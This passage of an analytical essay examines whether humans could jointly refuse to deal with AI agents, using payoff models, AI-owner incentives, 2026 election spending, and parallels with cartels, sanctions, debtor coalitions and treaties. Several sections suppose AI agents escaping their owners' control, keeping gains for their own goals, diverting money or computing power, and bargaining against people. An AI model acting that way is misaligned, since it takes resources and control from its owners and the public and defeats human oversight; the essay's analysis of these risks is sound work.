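| 10% | 0 | 3.89 |
| 20% | −5 | 2.50 |
| 40% | −15 | None needed |

A group with a 20 per cent stake in the AI agents would prefer no refusal, but it loses if it leaves alone without being paid while the other nine groups refuse. It does better if others leave with it. If three groups each have a 20 per cent stake, each gets 15 when all ten groups refuse, and 20 when the three leave together and the refusal fails. The AI side must pay about 11.4 to break the refusal when the groups own nothing, but these three owners would break it for free if they trusted one another to leave.

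The 10 per cent figure applies only to ten equal groups. In general, a party loses by refusing when its share of the AI side is larger than its share of the gains from refusing. One person's share of those gains is tiny. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, Dario Amodei will own 3.2 per cent of Anthropic's main class of shares after the company goes public. At the $74 share price assumed in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, his holding would be worth about $17.6 billion and the whole company roughly $1.3 trillion. If a worldwide refusal took half of the company's value and divided it equally among all people, Amodei would lose almost $9 billion and gain less than $100.

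### When the agents keep the gains

These calculations assume that the owners get paid. If AI agents escape their owners' control and keep the gains for their own goals, a stake in the AI side is worth nothing, and its holder, like everyone else, wins 5 from a full refusal.

If an owner is unsure what the agents will do, its choice depends on how much it owns and how likely it thinks the agents are to hand over the gains. A group that owns 20 per cent expects to lose by refusing only if it thinks the agents are more likely than not to hand them over. A group that owns everything expects to lose by refusing unless it puts that chance below 10 per cent. The largest owners would therefore be the last to change sides as evidence grew that the agents would not hand over the gains.

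Even when an AI has its own goals, a group that controls something the AI needs may not share everyone else's interests. Mohseni models a case in which 5 per cent of the population controls something the AI needs, such as computing power and its supply chain. The AI has half of the bargaining power, the small group has 35 per cent and everyone else has 15 per cent. If bargaining fails, members of the small group lose a fifth of the welfare they had before AI, and everyone else loses four-fifths.

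The small group stays as well off as before AI until the AI can produce about 92 per cent of its full output without human help, even if the AI gives human welfare no weight. The rest of the population becomes worse off much sooner. When the AI can produce half of its output alone, the rest keep their old standard of living only if the AI gives human welfare a weight of 0.81, against 0.19 for its own output. A weight of 0.73 is enough to maintain average welfare at that point, so average welfare could rise while most people became worse off. When the AI can produce 90 per cent of its output alone, the rest need a weight of 0.96 to keep their old standard of living.

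The exact weights depend on how Mohseni measures welfare and output. The gap between the groups comes partly from control of the input and partly from the assumptions about bargaining power and losses from conflict. If the rest of the population matched the small group on both assumptions, it would need no care from the AI at the halfway point. But it is reasonable to assume that the rest would bargain less well, because many of them can replace one another. A small group in this position would have little reason to join a general refusal until the AI was nearly independent, and by then the others would have little left to withhold.

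If AI stays a tool, Mohseni's model applies to the people who control it. The model's weight on human welfare then represents how much they value everyone else's welfare.

### Why owners may stop needing the public

At present, owners need the public as customers as well as workers, and they rely on governments that need taxpayers and soldiers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments' reliance on people may do more than elections to keep states serving their citizens. Most governments get most of their revenue from taxing their citizens, and even a dictator needs police officers who will follow orders. If AI did most of the work, a government could fund itself by taxing AI profits and enforce its decisions with machines. People might still vote and protest, but the government would have less to lose by ignoring them.

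This can happen without any AI seizing power. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and states to replace people because those that don't will fall behind those that do. Others, making a similar argument, call the result an "intelligence curse", after the resource curse, the tendency of countries with large oil or mineral wealth to neglect their people. A company or government that earns its money from AI gets no return on schools or wages, so it has less reason to pay for them. An owner in that position could side against the public and lose little.

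Oil states do not all fit this pattern. Norway was a stable democracy with a capable civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen. Oman and Equatorial Guinea earned similar amounts per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, both under autocrats who had ruled since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, Oman cut child deaths from 159 to 9 per thousand births, while Equatorial Guinea cut them only from 263 to 109. One explanation is that Oman's ruler faced a credible threat of revolt and used public services to win support. Rulers who do not need people's taxes may still need their consent, though Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI surveillance and policing would make revolt much harder.

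Owners could also lose control of their AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues point out that competition may force companies to hand decisions to systems that work too fast for anyone to oversee. Owners who had broken with the public would then have no more control than the public does, and nobody left to help them.

### Election spending in 2026

In the November 2026 US congressional elections, AI owners paid for both sides of a dispute over regulation. Leading the Future, a political committee, opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave it $25 million, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and their firm, which owns part of OpenAI, gave it $50 million. Reuters notes that federal requirements could reduce the industry's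 profits by slowing the release of new models.

Public First supports stricter rules, but its money also came from the industry. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that it raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. The donations could mean that Anthropic's owners fear AI more than OpenAI's do, or that they expect regulation to hurt their rivals more than Anthropic. Neither committee asked anyone to refuse to deal with AI agents.

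Public First spent more than $63 million and ten of its 17 candidates won, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races still undecided. Its higher success rate is weak evidence of influence because it backed many candidates in safe seats. In the most contested race, a June primary, Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law. Public First spent $15 million supporting him, but he lost.

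These committees account for only part of what AI owners spent. Elon Musk, who also owns an AI company, put more than $445 million into the election, nearly four times as much as the two committees combined. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million in all, mainly to Republicans, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*.

Voters limited what this money could buy. NDTV Profit cites an exit poll in which two-thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good, and reports that 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, who then endorsed state AI rules that the group's donors opposed. Politicians in 2026 still had reason to fear the public, so the stage that Kulveit and colleagues warn about had not arrived. But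 blocking a law is easier than passing one. After the election, Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate.

### Employees who opposed their companies

Many employees of AI companies own shares, but some have opposed their companies' leaders. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that at a tense meeting in May, OpenAI staff pressed the head of global affairs about the company's links to the committee Leading the Future. OpenAI publicly distanced itself from the committee on 1 June. After Bores lost, the protests grew, and the Brockmans dropped a planned second donation of $25 million. Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026) reports that Brockman said the committee had become a "distraction" at OpenAI.

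In leaked messages, staff warned that the donations were damaging OpenAI's reputation and might drive talented people to Anthropic, according to Emarat Al Youm's *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك".. رئيس "أوبن إيه آي" يرضخ لضغوط* (2026). The employees had leverage because a rival wanted to hire them. But a shareholder who cared only about OpenAI's value could have made the same argument, so the episode does not show that staff would accept terms that lowered the value of their shares.

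Jacob Coxon gave up Anthropic shares by resigning in September, after four months there and two months before any of his stock would have vested, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. Most earlier researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years and presumably kept their stock. Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, where he worked previously, so he kept part of his stake in the AI side.

Coxon wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", as Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners. He called for coordination between companies and perhaps a pause in improving AI models.

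Coxon's resignation suggests that an owner who expects AI to destroy the value of everything, including shares, may give up money to oppose it. But others with similar fears stay. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). In posts translated in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, Coxon says Anthropic's staff understand the risks but expect nobody to act responsibly, so they believe they must get there before their rivals. Better assurance that rivals will act responsibly might change their minds, even if a larger stake in the company would not.

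Coxon also urged researchers at AI companies to demand different conditions while they still could. One resignation does a company little harm, since another researcher can fill the post. A mass refusal by staff would do much more, though perhaps less each year as AI does more of the work. Mint reports that Claude wrote 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September.

### Owners as refusers

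Owners might also be better placed to refuse than anyone else. A company can legally switch off its agents or stop training new ones without persuading millions of workers to strike. It is also likely to see signs of danger before outsiders do.

Very few people may need to agree on which side an AI company takes. Anthropic's seven founders will jointly hold one share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters, and Mint reports that four of them can decide an ordinary issue. They can sell or give away 98 per cent of their other shares without losing this vote, and have made non-binding pledges to give away 80 per cent eventually. A trust with five trustees who have no financial interest in the company can elect most of the board, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. People who have control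 but little or no stake would personally lose almost nothing if the company refused to deploy its agents.

Anthropic's prospectus also warns that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more damage than insurance would cover. This gives owners a selfish reason for caution, but a limited one, because shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth. Suppose a company worth 50 can release an agent that has a 90 per cent chance of earning it 10 and a 10 per cent chance of causing 500 of damage and bankrupting it. The owners' expected gain is 9 and their expected loss is 5, so they release the agent. When everyone's gains and losses are counted, the expected result is a net loss of 41.

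Existing contracts make refusal more expensive too. Mint puts Anthropic's long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, at $900.9 billion. If the company stopped using that computing power, it might still have to pay for much of it, and its customers could turn to a rival.

### Changing what owners stand to gain

Spreading ownership would bring owners' interests closer to everyone else's, especially when the refusal is over a rule that benefits all. Under the safety rule from the earlier example, each of the ten groups gains 5 and the AI side loses 20. A group that owns the whole AI side gains 5 and loses 20, so it opposes the rule. If every group owns a tenth, each gains 5 and loses 2, so they all support it. When the refusal is over money, equal ownership makes refusing unnecessary, because the groups already receive the gains.

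Owning shares does not necessarily bring control. Anthropic's public shareholders will have less than half of the votes, however many people buy shares. Wider ownership would also not prevent the future that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which people live comfortably on income from capital but have less and less say over what the economy produces.

Profit sharing could give people an income from AI without requiring them to buy shares. Anthropic has issued shares to a public benefit subsidiary that will hold just under 5 per cent of the company, and the board may add up to 2 per cent more each time the share price rises by half. If the AI side in the ten-group example set aside 5 of its 100 for the public, each group would get 0.5. A full refusal would win each group 5, but if each group were only 80 per cent reliable, a refusal would win them about 2.1 each. Groups that doubted one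 another that much should therefore accept a binding promise of more than about a fifth of the gains.

The promise is hard to make binding. Mohseni recommends setting up such commitments while people can still stop the development of more independent AI, because later terms would reflect the AI's greater bargaining power. *Position* (2026), which favours taxing AI use, likewise argues that governments should pass the tax before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. But a tax also makes the government a kind of owner. If a government collects 20 per cent of the AI side's gains and passes none of it on, it loses by joining a full refusal, just as a shareholder with 20 per cent would. Paying the revenue directly to citizens would reduce this conflict.

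The other groups could instead pay an owner to refuse. Suppose one group owns 40 per cent of the AI side, the other nine own nothing, and the agents keep the remaining 60 per cent. A full refusal costs the owner 15 and gives the other nine 45, so they could pay the owner 16 and still be 29 better off. But if the group owned the whole AI side, it would lose 45 and the others would gain 45, so no payment could leave both better off. When the refusal is over money, side payments can work only if part of the gains would otherwise go to someone outside the ten groups. There is more scope for side payments when the refusal creates value, as the safety rule does, because the other nine groups would gain 45 from that rule, three times what a sole owner would lose.

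### Testing the owners' allegiance

An owner's support for a rule that would cost their own company the most would reveal more about their allegiance than support for regulation in general, because a rule may cost rivals more. If Anthropic's founders or OpenAI's investors backed a rule that cost their own company the most, they would be putting something ahead of the value of their shares.

Researchers could also compare how often employees criticise their company or resign over safety before and after the dates when they can sell their shares. A rise afterwards would suggest that employees had stayed quiet because of their shares. Researchers would also need to count resignations for other reasons, because people who have just become rich often leave anyway.

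Owners might also change their behaviour in response to evidence about who receives the gains. Auditors could check whether agents were diverting money or computing power to purposes their owners had not chosen. If they found this becoming common, owners with small stakes should be the first to favour refusal. If even those owners still opposed refusal, they would have a reason other than the income they expected from the agents, such as a belief that a less careful company would take their place.

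## How joint refusals by firms and states have held up

Some people at AI companies keep working because they expect a less careful rival to take their place if they stop. The history of joint refusals gives some idea of how often such fears come true. Firms have jointly withheld goods from customers, states have jointly cut off trade with other states, and debtors have tried to act together against banks. If humans refused to deal with the AI side (AI agents and the people they serve), it would be in the same position as those customers, sanctioned states and banks.

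### How long cartels last

In a cartel, competing firms agree to sell less, or charge more, than they would separately. Each member can profit by secretly undercutting the others, much as one group of people can profit by dealing with the AI side while others refuse.

Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, set out a simple condition for a cartel to hold. Suppose n equal firms share a profit of 1 in each period. A firm that undercuts the others takes the whole profit once, after which competition reduces profits to nothing. If the firm values a payoff one period away at a fraction d of the same payoff today, it does better to stay loyal when

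(1/n) / (1 − d) > 1

so d has to be above 1 − 1/n. That is 0.5 for two firms and 0.9 for ten. A period here is the time the other firms take to notice and respond. If ten firms need a year to notice, each has to value next year's profits at more than 90 per cent of this year's. If they notice within a month, about 28 per cent is enough. Quick detection can therefore make up for a large membership or a lack of patience.

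Cartels last about five years on average across the studies that Levenstein and Suslow surveyed, although the economist George Stigler argued in 1964 that secret price cuts would undermine most of them. Many collapse within a year, while others survive for decades. A cartel in aluminium phosphide lasted only from January to November 1990 because one major producer would not cooperate. The De Beers diamond cartel lasted a hundred years before it first broke down.

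Levenstein and Suslow (2010), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, examined 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. The cartels lasted a median of seven years and an average of 8.1. Of those that lasted more than five years, a third lasted more than ten.

These samples leave out most cartels. According to *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide*, most published estimates suggest that authorities uncover only 10 to 33 per cent of them. Cartels that failed within weeks probably attracted no attention, so the true average duration could be shorter. It could also be longer, since other cartels may have lasted for decades undetected.

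A joint refusal lasting seven years would be long enough to win terms from a buyer that could not do without the product, but it might be too short to work against AI agents that could learn within five years to replace the people refusing them.

### Why cartels end

Cheating ends fewer cartels than Stigler's argument suggests. In their 2006 survey, Levenstein and Suslow found that cartels most often failed because new producers entered the market or because members could not agree on new terms when conditions changed. Almost 80 per cent of the 81 later cartels ended with action by the authorities, and about a sixth broke up earlier because of cheating or growing competition from outsiders. Only six ended mainly because of cheating, and many others tolerated some cheating for years.

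The vitamin B6 cartel shows that outsiders can quickly make a refusal useless, even without any member defecting. Chinese producers' share of the world market rose from 3 per cent in 1991 to 48 per cent in 1993, and the cartel's members gave up soon afterwards. A refusal to deal with AI agents could fail in the same way if it covered today's suppliers but not the firms that could replace them.

The authorities ended a large share of the cartels partly because members chose to confess, since the first firm to do so can escape punishment. Rhône-Poulenc, a chemical company, belonged to cartels in methionine and methylglucamine. It gave evidence about the first in return for leniency and did not mention the second. Levenstein and Suslow explain that the methionine cartel no longer had much effect on prices, because Monsanto, a large and growing producer, had refused to join. The methylglucamine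 cartel worked, and its two members controlled the whole world market.

### What keeps members loyal

A third of the 81 cartels compensated members whose sales fell short of their agreed share, and these cartels were significantly less likely to break up. Cartels whose members retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to collapse. Retaliation may be as much a result of a cartel's problems as a cause of them, because firms have most reason to retaliate when cheating is already common.

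Penalties can still help if members agree on them in advance. Suslow's study of interwar cartels, cited in the 2006 survey, found that those with self-imposed penalties lasted longer. An executive explained that in the graphite electrode cartel, a firm caught cheating might have to give up some sales elsewhere. This compensates the other members without starting a price war that would hurt every member.

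In the ten-group example, a compensation scheme could pay groups that lose unusually large amounts by refusing. Without it, an AI side that knew which groups were short of money could buy them off first. Cartel members close to bankruptcy were too impatient to keep to their agreements. The evidence on interest rates, which affect everyone's patience, is less consistent. Levenstein and Suslow found no clear effect among the international cartels, but their *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, a study of more than 500 American cartels, found that break-ups were more likely when real interest rates were high.

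Many cartels also monitored their members. Some sold through a joint agency, so members could not secretly cut prices. European cartonboard producers reported their orders and sales to Fides, a Swiss company, which sent them the combined figures. The evidence that joint agencies prolong cartels is mixed. One study of American export associations found that a single sales agent made failure less likely, yet the median association with a joint agency lasted about 4.5 years, compared with 7.4 for those whose members shipped separately. Levenstein and Suslow suspect that many of the associations whose members shipped separately were not fixing prices at all. Members have little reason to leave an agreement that barely restricts them, so the fact that a refusal lasted does not prove it was effective.

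Customers can fight a cartel, as the AI side presumably would. Michael Dell, the founder of Dell, said in 2002 that the computer company would look for more suppliers of memory chips to defeat what he regarded as a cartel. But large customers sometimes side with the cartel. In the Netherlands, the biggest road builders colluded with suppliers of bitumen, a road-surfacing material, to get larger rebates than their smaller competitors. Human groups could similarly offer some AI companies better terms than others, which would give the favoured companies a reason not to fight the refusal.

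### How often sanctions succeed

Economic sanctions are restrictions on trade, finance or travel that states impose to change another state's conduct. Sanctions resemble a refusal to deal with AI agents more closely than cartels do, because states that impose sanctions usually want the other side to accept terms. The next table totals the results that Cato Unbound published for sanctions between 1914 and 2014, from a long-running database by the economist Gary Hufbauer and his colleagues.

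| Goal of the sanctions | Successes | Failures | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change | 23 | 23 | 50% |
| Regime change and democratisation | 29 | 61 | 32% |
| Military impairment | 10 | 22 | 31% |
| Other major policy changes | 10 | 26 | 28% |
| Disruption of military adventures | 4 | 16 | 20% |
| All goals | 76 | 148 | 34% |

Researchers disagree about what counts as a success. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Sanctions Dud* describes how the political scientist Robert Pape challenged an earlier edition of the same database, which counted 40 successes in 115 cases. Pape accepted only five of the 40, according to the course notes *Sanctions Effectiveness*. CNAS's *Five Key Conditions Associated with Successful Sanctions Outcomes* (2019) put the academic consensus on success rates at about 40 per cent for conventional trade and financial sanctions, if any meaningful change in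 behaviour counts, and about 20 per cent for most targeted ones.

*Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) gives more favourable figures, from a database of 1,547 sanctions cases between 1950 and 2023. Of the 455 cases meant to defend human rights, about 40 per cent ended in total or partial success, 15 per cent failed, 5 per cent ended in a negotiated settlement, and the rest were still in force. However, these judgements rely on official statements, mostly from the states that imposed the sanctions, and a government that wants to resume trade has a reason to say its sanctions worked.

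The databases may also miss some of the most effective refusals, because if a state gives in to a threat, nobody has to impose the sanctions. Felbermayr and colleagues think this may be why, before the 1970s, large countries were no more likely than others to impose sanctions on small ones. Likewise, if AI agents conceded as soon as they saw a credible refusal coming, there would be no refusal to count. Success rates for sanctions are therefore a poor measure of how much leverage the threat of refusal provides, though they do suggest that once a threat has failed, it is hard to win concessions by carrying it out.

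Modest demands succeeded more often than ambitious ones in Hufbauer's data, likely in part because the target loses less by agreeing. By the same logic, an AI side might give up a share of its income more readily than its plans to build more capable systems. The comparison between modest and ambitious demands is rough, since states may also choose different targets and stronger sanctions when they have larger goals.

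### Who undercuts sanctions

Sanctions by many states do more economic damage than sanctions by one, as Felbermayr and colleagues report from several studies. But even a large coalition may leave out the states that matter. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, European countries almost stopped buying its crude oil. China and India, attracted by lower prices, bought about 75 per cent of Russia's crude exports in the first quarter of 2023, compared with 26 per cent in 2021. Their purchases replaced a significant part of the trade Russia had lost.

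China and India had never joined the refusal, so they were not defecting from it. In *Busted Sanctions*, Early calls such countries third parties and examines their part in 96 cases of American sanctions between 1950 and 2002. Some third parties help a sanctioned state for political reasons and at their own expense, as the Soviet Union did with Cuba, but far more of them trade with it for profit. Even one country trading extensively with the target can greatly reduce the chance that sanctions succeed. Some of these countries may have started trading because the sanctions were already failing, which would make the effect of their trade look larger than it was.

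The United States' own allies were especially likely to profit from its sanctions. Early's *Sleeping With Your Friends' Enemies*, an earlier study of 77 cases between 1950 and 1990, found the same pattern. In Early's account, an alliance gives traders political cover, and allied governments would rather protect their own firms' business than help enforce American policy. Many of these firms are also well placed to trade with both sides.

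Iran's gold trade shows how a target can get around a joint refusal. In 2012, the European Union cut Iran off from SWIFT, the network banks use for international payments. Iran then sold gas to Turkey for Turkish lira and bought gold with the money. Much of the gold passed through Dubai, in the United Arab Emirates, where each traveller could legally bring in up to 50 kilograms. Turkey's gold exports to the Emirates rose from $7 million in July to $1.9 billion in August, and most couriers carried the gold in their hand luggage. Both countries were American allies, Turkey through NATO and the Emirates through close military ties since 1994.

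AI agents might be well suited to arrangements like this, since they can divide a purchase among many small sellers and route it through other countries. Firms and states that monitored only direct contracts with AI companies would miss such purchases. Stricter rules might not help much. Early finds that when the United States tightened its sanctions on Iran in the 1990s, the main effect seems to have been larger profits for Emirati traders.

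Those profits differ from the payments in the ten-group example, where each departure lowers the price of the next. A country that trades with a sanctioned state earns less as others join in, so later defectors have less to gain, which should slow a cascade. But this does little to protect a refusal that one or two large traders can break.

Sanctions also weaken over time when the target can adapt. Felbermayr and colleagues cite a study that found trade sanctions on Iran had raised its production in some farming sectors by up to 30 per cent. States that impose sanctions usually suffer small, brief losses, which helps them continue. They are less likely to lift financial and travel sanctions than other kinds, possibly because they lose so little from them. People who stopped working for AI agents or selling them electricity might lose much more, which would make a long refusal harder to keep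 up.

### Debtors against banks

A debt crisis struck Latin America in August 1982, and within months most governments in the region were negotiating with their creditors. If the largest debtors had all refused to pay at once, they could have done enormous damage. According to *Debt Relief*, the nine largest American banks had lent Latin America 177 per cent of their capital. Losing about 56 per cent of those loans would have wiped that capital out.

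Scamardella's *The Cartagena Consensus* describes a series of conferences where debtor governments discussed a common strategy. They never formed a debtors' cartel. At one meeting in Uruguay, six countries had been expected to take a hard line on capping interest rates. But Mexico was negotiating its own debt in Washington and argued that a strong statement would harm its position, so the group did not issue one (MEES, *Mexican Reticence Prevents Major Cartagena Announcement*).

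Mexico's caution resembles how a group might respond to a separate offer from the AI side. Mexico would have lost immediately from a joint declaration, while it would have shared any gain with the other countries. The banks only had to keep negotiating with countries individually to prevent the debtors from reaching an agreement.

Frieden, in *Comments*, adds that individual debtors usually had enough bargaining strength to get any concession the banks had granted another. This helped each debtor but weakened their reason to unite, because a country could wait for another to win better terms and then ask for the same. The ten groups face a similar problem when they all share the winnings regardless of who refused.

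The banks stayed united, and Frieden judges that the debtors did poorly against them, both individually and as a region. One explanation for why the banks held together and the debtors did not is that a joint default threatened all the banks at once, whereas each debtor could hope for a better deal of its own. Debtors also had divided interests at home. *A Fatal Flaw* (2018) links Mexico's acceptance of harsh terms partly to the position of its own banks, which gave the government more to lose from a confrontation. A country whose pension funds owned shares in AI companies might find it hard to join a refusal for the same reason.

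*The Debtors Agreement* (2015) argues that members of the group still obtained side payments by raising the possibility of joint action, but that in the long run these payments strengthened the creditors' system for restructuring debt. Each country used the group's leverage to improve its own terms, never to change the rules as a group.

Delay favoured the banks. By 1988, the nine largest had cut their Latin American loans to 84 per cent of their capital. A default would still have seriously threatened American banking, but the losses could no longer have exceeded these banks' combined capital. The debtors had the most leverage in the first years of the crisis, when they were least organised. If AI systems become less dependent on people, human groups that spend years negotiating with one another could lose leverage in the same way.

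### AI companies in 2026

In 2026, AI companies faced three choices about whether to hold back, none of which involved refusing to deal with AI agents. In February, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms for using its models. Within hours, OpenAI signed a contract that it said kept similar limits.

The Pentagon replaced Anthropic quickly, as Mohseni's bidding example would predict if it regarded the suppliers as interchangeable. Anthropic had refused alone, so OpenAI was not breaking a joint refusal. What the refusal achieved depends on how closely OpenAI's limits matched those Anthropic wanted. If they were as strict, the Pentagon accepted from one company what it had rejected from another, and Anthropic's stand may have helped to secure them. If they were weaker, the Pentagon avoided the stricter limits by changing supplier. OpenAI had an obvious interest in describing its terms as strict,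 so the wording of the contract and the way the Pentagon applied it would be better evidence than the company's account. The customer was also a government, which can pressure a supplier in ways an AI agent cannot.

In the same month, Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause, which had committed it to stop even if every rival carried on. A company in an assurance game would have good reason to add conditions, but a company that preferred to race would also want to escape the pledge, so the change fits both explanations. It does show that a promise a company can rewrite by itself gives its rivals little assurance. Cartel members at least had to consider how the others would react.

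In September, rival chief executives endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace, but Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, saw no need for an industry-wide slowdown. The methionine cartel had little effect on prices because Monsanto refused to join, but a company that stays out of a slowdown does less immediate harm if it is behind the leaders. If it were six months behind and the leaders halved their speed, it would need a year to catch up. If the leaders stopped, it would need six months. A partial slowdown can gain time without everyone's agreement, but only until the outsider catches up.

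The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to accept could provide the kind of monitoring that many cartels used, but they would not compensate a company that lost customers by releasing a model late. A delay would not always be evidence of a joint slowdown, since a company may hold back a model because it fears lawsuits or an accident of its own. The evidence would be stronger if a company delayed a model it considered safe enough to sell, and kept to the delay after a competitor released its own.

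## Treaties that states have reason to keep

No world government can compel a state to stay in a treaty, much as no court will make a firm keep to an illegal cartel's prices. Many treaties also let members withdraw after giving notice. A treaty to withhold something from the AI side (AI agents and the people they serve) would therefore last only as long as its members gained by keeping it.

### Barrett's test

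In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett applied a test from the theory of cartels to treaties. A treaty is self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Barrett wrote about pollution, where every country benefits when any one of them cuts its emissions. A refusal that makes AI agents safer also benefits every country, whichever one makes it.

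Suppose ten identical states can each refuse to admit unapproved AI agents. Refusing costs a state 5 in lost business and gives each of the ten states, including itself, a benefit of 2. A state that refuses alone has a net loss of 3, so none does. If all ten refuse, each gains 20 − 5 = 15.

Members of a treaty refuse only if refusing benefits them as a group. Two members would not refuse, because each would get 4 at a cost of 5. Three members would, because each gets 6 at a cost of 5, a net gain of 1. If one of the three leaves, the other two stop refusing and the leaver gets nothing, so it stays. In a treaty of four, each member has a net gain of 3, but one that leaves gets 6 because the other three keep refusing. For the same reason, an outsider would not join a treaty of three. A treaty of three is therefore stable, since no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. No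 larger treaty is stable, because a member would always gain by leaving.

In general, if refusing costs c and each refusal brings every state b, the stable treaty has the smallest number of members k for which

k × b > c

The next table keeps the cost at 5 and changes the benefit.

| Benefit to each state from each refusal | Members of the stable treaty | Total gain with that treaty | Total gain if all ten refuse |
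|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 45 | 150 |
| 4 | 2 | 70 | 350 |

The treaty has the fewest members when full cooperation would bring the largest gains. When each refusal does a lot of good, two or three states have reason to refuse regardless of what the others do, and the others can benefit without refusing. Barrett found the same pattern in his more general model.

The example assumes that states are identical and selfish, and that a treaty changes only which states refuse. Real treaties often do more, such as setting a minimum membership, penalising outsiders or paying reluctant states to join.

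### Minimum participation

States can design a treaty to take effect only when enough of them have ratified it. If the treaty in the example needs all ten, a state that stays out gets nothing instead of 15, so all ten ratify.

This works less well for keeping members than for recruiting them. If one state leaves after the treaty has started, the other nine get 13 each if they continue and nothing if they let it lapse, so they would probably amend the treaty and continue. The state that left would then get 18 instead of 15. A high minimum also gives every state a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never entered into force because it needs ratification by 44 named states, and several of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

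When states refuse to supply AI agents, the resources they control matter more than how many states take part. In the ten-group example, the AI side loses nothing until eight groups refuse, so a treaty that took effect with seven would burden its members and gain them nothing. It might be better for the treaty to take effect only once its members together hold a given share of the world's chip production or data-centre capacity.

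A state could cheat by ratifying the treaty, which helps to reach the minimum, and then understating how many chips it holds. It could also close its own data centres to agents while a company it owns rents out computing power elsewhere. Other members would see that the state had ratified but not who was using the servers.

### Trade restrictions and the Montreal Protocol

Penalties on outsiders can make joining worthwhile. Suppose every member of the treaty with a benefit of 2 restricts trade with every outsider, which costs the outsider 0.5 per member and costs the members nothing. With seven members, an outsider gets 14 − 3.5 = 10.5 by staying out and 16 − 5 = 11 by joining, so it joins, and then the last two do too. But with only three members, an outsider gets 4.5 by staying out and 3 by joining, so the treaty stays small.

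The states are now in an assurance game, in which a treaty with three members and a treaty with ten are both stable. Requiring at least seven members before the treaty takes effect would get the states from three to ten, because no state would have to give anything up until the penalties were strong enough to bring in the rest.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, combined the two devices. It took effect only after ratification by at least 11 states that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals. Members then had to stop buying these chemicals from non-members, and later to stop selling to them. The protocol now has 198 parties, including every member of the United Nations. A United Nations assessment in 2022 found that members had phased out about 99 per cent of the controlled chemicals. It projected that the ozone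 layer would return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica.

Barrett gives the trade restrictions much of the credit for the treaty's membership. Their contribution is hard to measure, because members seldom had to use them and other conditions also favoured joining. Manufacturers found substitutes for the chemicals, and American officials estimated that the United States would gain from deep cuts even if it made them alone. A state that gave up AI agents might lose much of its future growth, so getting it to join could take a much heavier penalty.

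Members of an AI treaty might refuse to sell chips or provide banking services to any state that admitted unapproved agents. The United States and its allies already have a group, Pax Silica, for protecting the chips, minerals and energy that AI needs. Its members have promised stronger safeguards against the theft and illicit transfer of sensitive AI technology, according to Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?*. The group is a response to competition with China and does not restrict what its members supply to AI agents, but a treaty could use the same controls.

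Those controls also show how cheating might work. Business Today reports that President Trump ordered a crackdown in November on companies suspected of sending Nvidia's advanced chips to China illegally, the third such action he had authorised in 2026. Buyers can also rent computing power from overseas data centres instead of importing chips. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the US Commerce Department moved on 16 November to restrict Chinese access to chips in those centres. A treaty member that wanted to help an outsider could license exports to a middleman and not ask where the chips went. The record of sanctions suggests that allies would be tempted to do this.

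The AI side can also pay members to leave. In the ten-group example, paying three groups a total of about 11.4 breaks the refusal and saves the AI side 50. Trade penalties would make this unprofitable only if each departing group lost more than about 12.9, over twice what a group could win by refusing. Like a fine on defectors, the penalties would also have to continue after the refusal ends.

### A club with a tariff

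The economist William Nordhaus proposed a simpler penalty in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members of his club agree on a minimum carbon price and charge the same tariff on all imports from non-members. He simulated 15 regions of the world, with tariffs of up to 10 per cent. Without a tariff, no club that cut emissions substantially was stable. A tariff of a few per cent brought in most or all of the regions when the club required a carbon price of $25 a ton, but at $100 a ton even a 10 per cent tariff left many outside.

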